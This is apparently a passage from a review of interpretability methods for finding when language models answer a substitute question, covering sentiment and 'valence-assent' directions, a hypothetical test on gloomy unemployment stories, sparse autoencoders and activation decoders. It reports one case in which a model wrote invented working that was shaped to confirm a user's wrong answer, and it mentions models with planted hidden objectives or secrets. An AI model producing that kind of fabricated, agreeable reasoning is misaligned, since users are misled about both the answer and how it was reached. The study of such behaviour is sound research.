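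The new detector and LIME separated planted names from random ones about equally well by AUROC, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. The new detector left a wider gap between the scores of the two groups, which helps when nobody knows in advance where to set the threshold. It also needs only one run of the model, whereas LIME needs a thousand or more. On reviews without planted names, it detected a natural shortcut: in one review, the "10" in the rating "4/10" got the highest score.

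A high score shows where the label information is, but not how it got there. A model that had read the whole review might store its conclusion at the final full stop, and the detector would then highlight that full stop. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge this. The detector can help researchers choose which words to change next, but a high score alone cannot show that the model ignored the rest of the text.

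### Irrelevant numbers in estimation questions

*Anchoring* is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards itself. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) traced it in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of each. The experiments used 100 estimation questions with nine possible answers each, including the correct one, a low number and a high number. In one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the low and high numbers were 15 and 49. An irrelevant sentence about a slot machine came before the question and contained either the low or the high number. The control prompt replaced that number with a string of Xs of the same token length.

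They measured the effect as

*m* = logit(correct answer) − logit(answer matching the irrelevant number)

and compared *m* with and without the number. It fell on average in every model, by between 0.12 and 7.10, so the irrelevant number always became a stronger competitor. The models' average estimates also moved towards it, by 2 to 20 percent of the range of options. The two measures agreed only moderately, with rank correlations from 0.18 to 0.75, so *m* does not capture everything the number did.

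Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's estimates moved in the expected direction for both the low and the high number on 66 percent of questions when it had nine options, but on only 2 percent when it had two. An investigator who tested only two options might have concluded that the numbers did not affect the model's estimates.

Owusu and colleagues used attribution patching to rank the model's nodes and edges. They then ran the control prompt, replacing the activity of all but the highest-ranked parts with activity from the prompt containing the number. They used the recovery formula to calculate the share of the difference in *m* that the retained parts preserved. They repeated this while keeping between 0.1 and 100 percent of the model, and summarised the results as the area under the resulting curve.

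The best edge method, which used integrated gradients, scored 0.92 to 0.97, and the simplest node method scored 0.36 to 0.67. Each score is an average over sets of many sizes, so 0.97 does not mean that a small set of edges recovered 97 percent of the effect. The way the score is calculated gives 0.25 even to a method that recovers nothing until its set includes the whole model. Random sets of edges scored 0.25 to 0.33, so the lowest node scores were not far above chance. Part of the edge method's advantage is expected, because selecting connections allows a finer choice than keeping or discarding whole components.

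The models mostly used the same routes for low and high numbers. When Owusu and colleagues kept the top 5 percent of edges for each, about two thirds were the same, and edges ranked for one worked almost as well for the other over the full range of sizes. The routes ran mainly through the middle and later layers in the Qwen models and through earlier layers in the Llama models.

Small sets of edges transferred less reliably between base and instruction-tuned models. For low numbers, the top 5 percent of edges in Qwen2.5-7B recovered 0.92 of the effect in that model, but the top 5 percent from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 0.29 of it. In instruction-tuned Llama, recovery fell from 0.41 to 0.17 when the ranking came from the base model. Transfer was usually better for high numbers, and better with larger sets of edges.

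The study varied only the irrelevant number, which is half of the crossed test. It showed which routes carry the number's influence, but not how much the models' knowledge of the correct answer still contributed. Measuring that would require the other half, which uses pairs of similar questions with different correct answers. Post-training can change which edges matter most, so an investigator who finds a substitution in a base model should repeat the test on the version people will use.

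## When sentiment stands in for a factual trend

The crossed patching test works only if a model keeps tone and trend separate enough for an investigator to change one without the other. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that models do this. It reports that they represent "good" and "true" along much the same direction. If this is right, a gloomy passage could push a model towards "no" whatever the question, and swapping the tone of an unemployment story would also disturb the model's judgment of the facts.

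### A direction for sentiment

The search for tone inside language models began with small models. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models trained only to predict text. They used a template to generate one-line film reviews in which the writer, for example, found a film incredible and enjoyed it, or found it horrible and hated it. They then used five methods, including the difference of class means, logistic regression and distributed alignment search (DAS), to find directions in the hidden states of GPT-2 small that separated positive from negative adjectives. In the first layer, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

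The direction also tracked sentiment in ordinary web text. Tigges and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the tokens with the most extreme readings, and its labels matched the readings 78 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the method. In 27 examples of negation, such as "don't doubt it", the reading at the negated word usually switched sign between the first layer and the tenth, so the later readings reflected more than the sentiment of the word by itself.

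To test whether models use this direction, Tigges and colleagues paired phrases from real film reviews that Pythia-1.4B had labelled correctly. In a single layer, they swapped only the part of the hidden state along the direction. The model's label flipped in 53.5 percent of cases with the DAS direction, compared with 0.6 percent for a random direction. With directions from the other four methods, it flipped in 12 to 17 percent. DAS can work through routes the model doesn't normally use, so 12 to 17 percent is the more cautious estimate.

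In another experiment, they removed the direction from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8B. The test used only reviews the model had got right, so accuracy started at 100 percent. It fell to 62 percent, and since guessing would score 50, the model lost 76 percent of its accuracy above chance. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much. The model had evidently stored a phrase's sentiment at the comma after it and used it later. In template stories about people who love or hate parties, swapping the states at the commas changed the logit difference about as much as swapping those at the words before them (37 and 38 percent). When 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each phrase, the full stops mattered slightly more than the phrases themselves.

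All of these tasks asked about sentiment, or about feelings that depended on it, so a model that used the sentiment direction was answering the question it was asked. The experiments show that tone can be located inside a model and that changing it there can change an answer, but they don't show that tone affects answers about facts. They also suggest that, in the unemployment stories, an investigator who probes or patches only words such as "grim" may miss much of the tone, because the model may have stored it at the punctuation.

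Researchers have since found similar structure in much larger models. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues extracted 171 emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two main axes among them were *valence* (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and *arousal* (how intense it is). *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) points out that a simple contrast between positive and negative sentences can mix the two. A tone probe trained on serene and furious passages might therefore partly detect intensity.

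### Deciding what counts as tone

The word "sentiment" can also mislead. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, asked GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 8B to label tweets by sentiment, by emotional valence and by *stance*, meaning the writer's opinion of a politician. The sentiment labels agreed with the valence labels much more often than with the stance labels. Burnham estimated that a sentiment prompt would classify at most about two thirds of opinions correctly.

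Economic news makes this problem worse because a sentiment label may already contain the trend. The coding scheme in *Economic Reality, Economic Media and Individuals' Expectations* (2020) counts a rise in unemployment as negative and a fall as positive. A probe trained on such labels would learn tone and trend together, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the *model* could not distinguish them. For the unemployment stories, readers should rate the tone of each passage with the figures removed.

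### One axis for "good" and "true"

Lu and colleagues began with 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct either to choose between A (support) and B (oppose) or to give a rating from 0 to 9. They recorded the hidden states at the last prompt position and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For this step they used 134 of the statements, chosen to roughly balance support and opposition.

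At layer 28 of 48, the first component explained 26.3 percent of the variance. A statement's position along it correlated with the model's choice at 0.892, and no other component's correlation exceeded 0.3. Lu and colleagues picked this layer because the components from the two answer formats were most alike there, with a correlation of 0.761.

They then derived two more axes in the same way. The word-valence axis came from 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", that the model labelled "positive" or "negative". The truth axis came from 100 claims about the alphabet, such as "a comes before b", that the model labelled "right" or "wrong". For the words, readings on the original axis and the word-valence axis had a correlation of 0.964. For the alphabet claims, readings on the original axis and the truth axis had a correlation of 0.995. A similar test with simple sums gave 0.988. Lu and colleagues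 called the original axis the *valence-assent axis*, where assent means accepting a claim as true.

Adding this direction to the model's hidden states changed its answers on other tasks. It shifted the model's ratings of news headlines, and its choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". It also changed factual answers. On 30 yes-or-no questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, which the model normally got 83 percent right, each unit of steering towards the right answer multiplied the odds of giving it by about 400. Steering the other way reduced them just as sharply. (One unit was the strongest push in Lu and colleagues' working range.)

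Steering also changed the written reasoning. On a question about toads and frogs, the model focused on their differences when steered towards "no" and on their biological relationship when steered towards "yes". When it was steered to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, its explanation was that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis makes the model fit its reasoning to a verdict.

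Some of their results suggest a looser connection. Steering also changed the answers when the model had to answer first and explain afterwards, so the model may have produced some of the false reasoning to justify an answer it had already given. Steering away from the truth produced more cases in which the reasoning was correct but contradicted the answer.

Lu and colleagues found the main effects in all eight models they tested, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In each model, steering shifted value judgments and headline ratings, and it made false but coherent reasoning more likely on the TruthfulQA questions. They left four of the models out of the steering test on alphabetical ordering because those models were too inaccurate at the task.

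### What the axis may be measuring

The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 are weaker evidence of a shared axis than they look, because they compare readings of particular items rather than the directions themselves. The directions correlated at only 0.556 (valence) and 0.640 (truth). Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would correlate far less, but these directions are still far from identical.

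Both sets of figures can be true at once. Suppose the valence axis and the judgment axis have a cosine similarity *c*, which is close to their correlation if each vector's entries average about zero. The words have a standard deviation σ₁ along the valence axis and σ₂ along the part of the judgment axis at right angles to it. The correlation between the two sets of readings is then

*r* = *c*σ₁ / √(*c*²σ₁² + (1 − *c*²)σ₂²)

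With *c* = 0.556, *r* reaches 0.964 if σ₁ is about 5.4 times σ₂. Eighty strongly positive or negative words could easily be spread that unevenly, and the readings would then agree almost perfectly even though the axes were 56 degrees apart.

The axis might also represent the answer the model is about to give. Lu and colleagues found it at the last position of the prompt, and in their comparison tasks the favourable answers were "positive" and "right". On the alphabet claims, positions along the axis predicted the model's answers better than they predicted the truth in seven of the eight models. Gemma-2-9B, for example, got only 51 percent of these claims right, and its axis predicted its answers with an AUROC of 1.000 and the truth with 0.706. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, with 0.938 for its answers and 0.999 for the truth, so its axis must have represented more than the answer it was about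 to give.

If the axis mainly represents a coming "yes", the steering results are unsurprising, since pushing a model towards "yes" should change its factual answers. The choices between "correct" and "incorrect" suggest that the axis is somewhat connected to favourable words in general. But no version of the steering test shows that a passage's tone ordinarily moves the model along this axis, or that this movement changes what the model reports about the facts.

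*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) comes closer to testing this. A model wrote several short passages about each of two meaningless "zones". Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished text through the model again, so the visible text was identical in every condition. During this second run, they steered the model by adding a positive or negative direction to its hidden states, but only at the parts about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking which zone the model would rather continue in, so it did not act directly on the choice.

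In five of seven open-weight models, the added valence still affected the choice in proportion to its strength. Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The valence seemed to be attached to the zone rather than to the model's own mood, because it affected the model's predictions of another person's choice just as much. So valence attached to earlier text can influence a later answer even when the text is unchanged. Choosing a zone for its pleasantness is sensible, though, unlike using a passage's pleasantness to decide whether 5.8 is lower than 6.1.

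### Separating a judgment from its expression

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, developed a method that could help decide between these readings of the valence-assent axis. They gave models the same material under different instructions, such as to say whether a proposed answer was correct, to say whether it was *incorrect*, or to say "no" if it was correct. Changing the instruction changes the right word to respond with but not the quality of the proposed answer.

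For each item, they subtracted the hidden state under one instruction from the hidden state under another. They then found the few directions along which these differences were largest, usually about eight, and called the space they span the *expression subspace*. If **w** is a probe's direction and the columns of **E** are perpendicular directions of length 1 spanning this subspace, the corrected probe is

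**w**′ = **w** − **EE**ᵀ**w**

This removes the part of the probe that varies with how the model has to express its answer. Jang and colleagues call what remains the *isolated judgment*. They needed no correctness labels to find **E**, but they did use them to fit **w**.

The table shows each probe's average AUROC against the correct labels. For every row, Jang and colleagues fitted the ordinary probe on plain questions such as "Is the proposed answer correct?" and excluded the instruction being tested when they estimated the expression subspace.

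| Instruction | Ordinary probe | Isolated judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the answer incorrect?** | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| **"No" means correct** | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| **Does the conclusion not follow?** | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| **Is the response unsafe?** | 0.480 | 0.891 |

On one set of trivia questions, negating the questions lowered the ordinary probe's score for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.174, so the probe was mostly tracking the model's next word. The isolated judgment scored 0.829.

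The interference appeared late in the network. Halfway through, the ordinary probe scored about 0.78 whether the question was plain, negated or answered with reversed words. At 90 percent of the depth, it scored 0.813 on the plain question but only 0.632 on the negated one. Lu and colleagues took their axis from 58 percent of the way through Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models that Jang and colleagues studied. That depth is some evidence that the axis represented agreement with a statement and not merely the next word.

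A direct check would be to measure the axis under several wordings of the unemployment question. The table shows what to expect for a gloomy passage that reports a fall in unemployment, assuming the model answers correctly.

| What the axis represents | "Did unemployment fall?" | "Did unemployment rise?" | "Did it fall?", with "no" meaning that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend** | High | High | High |
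| **Tone** | Low | Low | Low |
| **Agreement with what the question proposes** | High | Low | High |
| **A coming "yes"** | High | Low | Low |

Models often fail to follow reversed instructions, so an investigator should first check that the model can use "no" to mean "it fell" in passages with a neutral tone.

Jang and colleagues did not test tone, and their method would not remove its influence. If a model judges that unemployment rose because a passage sounds gloomy, that remains its judgment regardless of how it has to express the answer. Isolating the judgment can show what the model concluded, but the investigator still has to find out whether the model relied on the figures or the tone.

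### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's answer follows a passage's tone or the factual trend when the two conflict, either for economic news or for beliefs about how the world is changing.

In the closest study, *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B passages with different emotional tones and asked neutral factual questions about them. The model answered 48 percent correctly when the passage was neutral, 36 percent when it was happy and 34 percent when it was sad. Different tones came with different passages, so the emotional ones may have been harder to read. Accuracy alone also cannot show whether the errors followed the tone, that is, whether the model gave too many favourable answers on happy passages and too many unfavourable ones on sad passages.

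Work on economic news has mostly set out to measure tone. *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026) uses language models to build an index of mood in economic reporting. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) used models to identify articles about uncertainty over economic policy, then classified the tone of those articles separately. More than 80 percent were neutral, so the models were not simply picking out negative articles. But this does not show whether they would have picked out the same articles if the news had been rewritten in a gloomier style.

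Gapminder's *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* describes a test of chatbots with 365 factual questions, each in 108 versions. The wording sometimes changed the answers a great deal. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct 14 percent for North America's share of the world's waste when it had to explain its answer in steps, but 42 percent when it had to write a museum poster. Gapminder varied the task and format of the questions, but did not test a cheerful or gloomy tone that conflicted with the facts.

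*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) found that eight models rated the world as less good and less safe than a sample of 5,171 adults did. In a separate comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on both measures, while the post-trained version scored lower. These questions were about attitudes. A model with a bleak outlook might underestimate progress, but it could also call the world dangerous and still know that child mortality has fallen.

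Separately, *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) found that the emotional tone of a user's question influenced the tone of GPT-4's reply, but that this effect disappeared on sensitive subjects such as politics and medical ethics.

### Running the unemployment stories through the tests

Nobody has run the tests below, and all of their results are hypothetical.

The investigator uses all four versions of the 100 stories from the constructed example. Each prompt gives the figures first, then the mood details, then the question, and finally the instruction to answer "yes" or "no". The hidden states over the passage therefore cannot contain an answer to the question, which the model has not yet read, and the states at the figures are the same whether the details that follow are cheerful or gloomy.

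**Where to probe.** The investigator fits the tone probe at the punctuation after the mood details and again at the end of the question. The trend probe belongs at the end of the question, where the model has been able to compare the figures but has not yet processed the instructions for answering. Both probes are also worth fitting at the last position of the prompt, in layers about half to three quarters of the way up the model.

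A third probe, also at the last position, reads the model's own judgment. The investigator trains it on the model's answers to "Did unemployment fall?", correct or not, and removes the expression subspace. That subspace should come from neutral passages on other subjects, such as whether rainfall or school enrolment fell, so that removing it doesn't also remove tone.

Suppose the trend probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on the conflict items the model gets wrong. The model has represented the trend in most of these cases. If the isolated judgment scores 0.15 against the true trend on the same items, the model has the right information but its conclusion follows the tone. If the isolated judgment scores 0.85, the model has probably reached the right conclusion and failed to express it, which is not a substitution.

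Irrelevant text can disturb such readings even when it has no emotional content. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that probes for whether a model accepts a statement often responded to unrelated sentences, and even random characters, placed before the statement. Each story therefore also needs a version with neutral mood details.

For patching, the investigator reuses the crossed test's gloomy passage about falling unemployment and its two donors. The tone swap copies the donor's hidden states at the details that set the mood, including the punctuation. The trend swap copies them from the first figure to the end of the passage, because later positions may also contain information about the figures. The investigator tries one layer at a time, then repeats the swaps at the end of the question.

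The investigator makes the tone swap for each of three questions: whether unemployment fell, whether it rose, and something unrelated to mood or jobs, such as whether the café owner appears. In the table, + means the swap pushes the answer towards "yes", − means it pushes the answer towards "no", and 0 means it has little effect.

| Swap and question | The model uses the trend | A cheerful tone favours any "yes" | The model answers "does this sound cheerful?" | The model treats tone as a sign of the trend |
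|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tone swap, "Did it fall?"** | 0 | + | + | + |
| **Tone swap, "Did it rise?"** | 0 | + | + | − |
| **Tone swap, unrelated question** | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| **Trend swap, "Did it fall?"** | − | − | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are substitutions. The second column is what we would expect from the valence-assent account if a passage's tone moves the model along the axis. A cheerful tone would make "yes" more likely in every case, but the figures would still affect the answer. This would be a bias, and it could cause errors when the figures have only a weak effect, but the model would still be answering the question about unemployment.

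Let *d*fall and *d*rise be the average changes in the logit difference Δ when the tone swap accompanies each question. Two simple averages separate a general push towards "yes" from the use of tone as evidence about unemployment:

general push = (*d*fall + *d*rise) / 2

tone as evidence = (*d*fall − *d*rise) / 2

If *d*fall is +2.4 and *d*rise is −2.0, the general push is only 0.2 and the use of tone as evidence is 2.2. Suppose also that the trend swap changes Δ by −0.1 in the gloomy passages but by −2.8 in neutral ones. The larger change would show that the swap works and that the model uses the trend in neutral passages. Together, these results would establish that tone had displaced the trend in the gloomy passages.

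If the tone swap instead changes Δ by about +0.6 under all three questions, and the trend swap changes it by −2.9, the results count against substitution. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a bias toward answering "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. If that bias is constant, it cancels out of these figures.

A small average effect of the trend swap also needs a margin of error. If the change has a standard deviation of 1.5 across the 100 stories, the standard error of the average is 0.15, and the 95 percent interval around −0.1 runs from about −0.4 to +0.2. The trend's effect could then be at most about a seventh of its size in neutral passages. With ten stories, the interval would run from about −1.2 to +1.0, which is too wide to show that the model had ignored the trend.

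Some of the tone swap's effect may come from the content of the added details rather than their tone. Sunshine, for instance, might suggest summer, when seasonal jobs reduce unemployment. Berg and Kaiser's design can test this. The investigator adds the tone direction to the hidden states over a neutral passage, but not over the question that follows. If this shifts the answers in the same pattern as the tone swap, and random directions of the same length do not, tone itself is probably responsible. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the added direction may not reproduce every effect of cheerful writing.

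The steering must also be weak. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a model towards anger made its writing barely coherent, and a model in that condition might get the unemployment question wrong for reasons unrelated to tone.

Finally, to test whether tone influences the answer through the shared valence-assent axis, the investigator can repeat the tone swap while holding the model's position on that axis at its original value. If tone does act through the axis, the change in Δ should shrink. At the last position in a late layer, however, it would shrink for almost any cause, because the axis there may represent the answer itself. A more informative test holds the position on the axis fixed at the end of the question, in a middle layer, after removing the expression subspace from the axis. Suppose *d*fall then dropped from 2.4 to 0.3,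 but stayed at 2.4 when a random direction was held fixed instead. Tone would then be influencing the answer through something close to the axis that Lu and colleagues described. If *d*fall stayed near 2.4 with the axis held fixed, tone would be influencing the answer some other way, and the shared axis would not explain the substitution.

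## Looking for a substitute question nobody has named

The tests so far all require the investigator to suspect a particular substitute question already. An investigator who had never thought of tone would not have trained a tone probe or chosen a cheerful donor, and would have only a list of unemployment stories that the model kept getting wrong. Several methods can help turn such a list into a candidate substitute question. They output features, graphs, directions or short descriptions of a hidden state, which a person still has to turn into a question and test.

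### Testing a candidate

The search needs its own items, separate from those used to check what it finds. The investigator can look for clues in half of the stories and use the other half, still unread, for a first check. A stricter check uses new conflict items written after the investigator has stated the candidate question.

A clue usually fits more than one question. Suppose the model's hidden states on the stories it gets wrong contain a pattern that is also strong when it reads other texts about rain and closed shops. The model might be answering "does this sound cheerful?" or "is the local economy doing well?" New passages can distinguish the two. In both passages below, unemployment fell.

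| New passage | Correct answer | "Does this sound cheerful?" | "Is the local economy doing well?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain, a lost football match, busy shops** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Sunshine, a won football match, closed shops** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the model gets 15 of 40 passages wrong in the first kind but only 3 of 40 in the second, tone is the better candidate. A general preference for "no" could not explain the gap, because it would cause equally many errors in both kinds.

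Automated methods can produce dozens of candidates, so the investigator should divide the usual 5 percent significance threshold by the number of candidates. With twenty candidates, each has to pass at 0.25 percent. Those that pass can then go through the same probing and patching tests as any other suspected substitute question.

### Features and the circuits they form

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

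**h** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is a direction, each *f* is how strongly that direction is present, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once, so nearly all the *f* values are zero at any one token. The directions are called *features*, and no one specifies in advance which ones the network should find. A person or another language model names each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

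A *feature circuit* is a map that shows which features affect an answer and how they affect one another. Researchers can estimate these effects by applying attribution patching to features instead of whole states.

Suppose a feature has an activity of 3.0 in a story the model gets wrong and 0.5 in a similar story it gets right, and Δ falls by 0.4 for each unit of activity. The activity differs by 2.5, so the estimated effect on Δ is 2.5 × (−0.4) = −1.0, a shift towards "no". If the texts that activate this feature most are obituaries and accounts of bad weather and defeats, the investigator has a reason to consider tone as the basis of the substitute question.

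Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to remove a gender cue from a classifier. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in its training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely largely on gender. The researchers inspected the features in its circuit and switched off those they judged unrelated to profession. The classifier then did much better on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated, although they had not used any such biographies to correct it.

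They judged whether a feature was relevant to the task, which doesn't require naming the cue beforehand, so the method is attractive for an open search. But they had planted the gender cue themselves, and gender is easy to recognise in a list of features. A feature for "sentences that end in a subordinate clause" would be much easier to miss.

An investigator also cannot find a feature that the sparse autoencoder has not learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bricken and colleagues in which AI agents searched for an objective planted in a model. The agents found it using an autoencoder trained on the documents that had taught the model about the objective, but failed with one trained without those documents. An investigator who doesn't know what the model is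 doing cannot know which documents to include.

### Following one answer back to its causes

An *attribution graph* shows the features active as a model answers one prompt, with arrows for each feature's estimated effect on later features and on the answer. The investigator starts at the answer and follows the strongest arrows backwards.

Anthropic's best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. On paper this looks like a calculation. In the graph, however, the 0.8 depended on the user's 4. The model had worked backwards to find a cosine that would give the suggested answer. (The real cosine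 is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.)

The graph points to a substitute question, "what value here would lead to the user's answer?", that does not appear in the written working. It also provides a way to confirm this. If the user suggests 2 or 3 instead, the cosine the model states should change to fit, and the same should happen with other large numbers whose cosines the model cannot calculate internally.

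Such a graph explains one answer to one prompt, and reading it takes time. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For a list of 78 wrong answers, an investigator would probably draw graphs for a handful and look for routes that the graphs share.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) developed a method for long written answers. They gave descriptions of moral disputes to Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, with or without a suggestion that the narrator was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent for Gemma and from 72.3 to 62.5 percent for DeepSeek. Using a keyword search and then manual reading, they found that Gemma acknowledged the suggestion in at least 4 of 500 responses and DeepSeek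 in at least 113.

Im and colleagues kept each response fixed and compared the model's next-word probabilities with and without the suggestion. They trained a small network to edit the hidden states of one version so that its probabilities matched the other's. They then used integrated gradients to score the edit at each position by how much it contributed to the match. When they deleted individual edits, the scores tracked the resulting damage moderately well, with median rank correlations of 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. The size of an edit tracked the damage less well, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.53.

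The output shows which positions were influential and which words became more or less likely. In one response, for example, removing the suggestion's influence made Gemma more likely to describe a person as feeling "guilt" and less likely to call them "suspicious". A reader could infer from several such changes that something was biasing the model against the storyteller.

The high-scoring positions were mostly spaces, line breaks, punctuation and words from the question. Im and colleagues therefore guessed that these positions carried the suggestion's influence, and tested this by patching the original models there, without the trained network. This moved the models' outputs towards those of the other prompt. Someone using only token scores, like the detector in the film-review study, might have dismissed a high score on an indentation as noise.

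This method explains how a known change to the prompt takes effect, so it only partly solves the problem of an unnamed cue. An investigator could apply it to two stories with the same figures but different answers and use the changes in wording as clues to what separates them.

### Which operation is the model carrying out?

A substitute question often requires a different operation from the original. Comparing 6.1 with 5.8, for example, is a different operation from judging mood, so evidence about which operation the model performed could narrow the search.

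Two papers from 2023, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* by Hendel and colleagues and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* by Todd and colleagues, found that a single vector, called a *task vector* or *function vector*, can represent an operation. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", the hidden states before the next answer contain a vector that amounts to "give the opposite". When the researchers inserted this vector into the hidden states for a prompt without examples, the model tended to produce opposites.

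An investigator could collect vectors for operations such as comparing two numbers, judging tone, naming a topic and copying a stated fact, and see which of them the model's state most resembles just before it answers about unemployment. The investigator could also copy that state into a prompt containing only the word "funeral" or "holiday". If the model then answered "no" for "funeral" and "yes" for "holiday", it would seem to be judging mood. Either result would need the usual patching controls, and the first method can only find operations that someone has thought to include.

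It is also unclear how general these vectors are. Quirke's known task vector, for example, could not override an explicit instruction. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, looked for directions that would help a model solve a problem without writing out its reasoning. They let Llama 3.1 8B reason at length, then copied individual hidden states from that reasoning into a run that asked for only the answer. For each question, they built a direction from the states that produced the right answer and those that did not.

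Turning a single hidden state towards a question's own direction raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46 to 85 percent, compared with 69 percent for written reasoning. When the researchers instead used the average direction for each task, accuracy fell back to 46 percent. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with 52 percent for direct answers, 86 for a question's own direction and 50 for the average. If the directions mainly encoded how to do a task, the average should have worked better. They may largely encode material specific to each question, including its answer, because the researchers selected the states by whether they led to the right answer.

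A broader distinction, between recalling and reasoning, may be easier to read. It matters for substitutions like those in the altered riddles, where a model seems to recall the solution to a familiar riddle instead of reading the one in front of it. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed

**r** = (mean **h** on questions that need reasoning) − (mean **h** on questions that need recall)

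at the last token of the question. The reasoning questions included school mathematics problems and the recall questions included trivia. GPT-4o sorted a further set of exam questions by scoring each from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning). In Llama 3 8B, the position of an exam question's hidden state along **r** had a rank correlation of 0.840 with GPT-4o's score. In Mistral 7B it was 0.752. The same direction separated the two groups across subjects and languages, and programming problems, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary. Hong and colleagues also report that pushing hidden states along **r** improved the models' reasoning.

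The correlations are with GPT-4o's judgement of what a question *requires*, and a model can recall an answer to a question that requires reasoning. A riddle about a cowboy might also get the same reading in its original and altered forms because both look like riddles. It is therefore more useful to compare altered riddles with one another. If those the model gets wrong lie further towards recall than those it gets right, recall becomes a plausible explanation for the errors. The direction would still not show what the model recalled. To find out, the investigator could give the model the opening of the altered riddle, see which familiar text it continues with, and write new alterations of that text.

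### Asking a second model about the hidden states

The methods above leave the interpretation to a person, but since late 2024 researchers have also trained language models to do some of it. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a *decoder*, a model that takes another model's hidden states as part of its input and answers questions about them in plain language.

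To create training examples, they gave a model an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, followed by an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is. In many examples they saved only the hidden states from the ordinary question, so that the decoder could not copy the instruction. They inserted these states into the decoder where words would normally go, and trained it to answer questions such as "What is the model's goal?" The full set had 16,732 examples.

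The decoder correctly answered 70 percent of factual questions about people, countries and products on average, compared with 38 percent for linear probes and 32 percent for a copy of the model without the training. In another test, a model had a hidden instruction to pretend to be a particular scientist. The decoder, given only the hidden states over the user's messages, identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the whole conversation.

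In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about texts and tasks of predicting the words just before or after a hidden state. They tested these decoders, called activation oracles, on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. The oracles identified a secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For a secret instruction hidden in code, the figures were 59 and 52 percent.

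In an open search, the decoder could suggest a candidate in words. An investigator could insert the hidden states from the end of the unemployment question and ask, "What is the model basing its answer on?" The decoder might answer, "the gloomy mood of the passage". The investigator's question must not mention tone, or the decoder could take the idea from the wording.

### Reading the computation or guessing from the prompt

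However, a decoder could give the same answer without detecting anything about the model's computation. The hidden states contain traces of the passage, so the decoder could recover from them that the passage was gloomy and infer, as a person might, that gloom had influenced the answer. It could infer the same about a model that had compared the figures perfectly.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that this is a serious problem, because the factual test from *LatentQA* doesn't require access to the hidden states. They repeated the test and compared the decoder with an ordinary copy of the model that received the text of the prompt but no hidden states. Both averaged 0.64. With another model, Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy scored higher, at 0.68 to 0.61.

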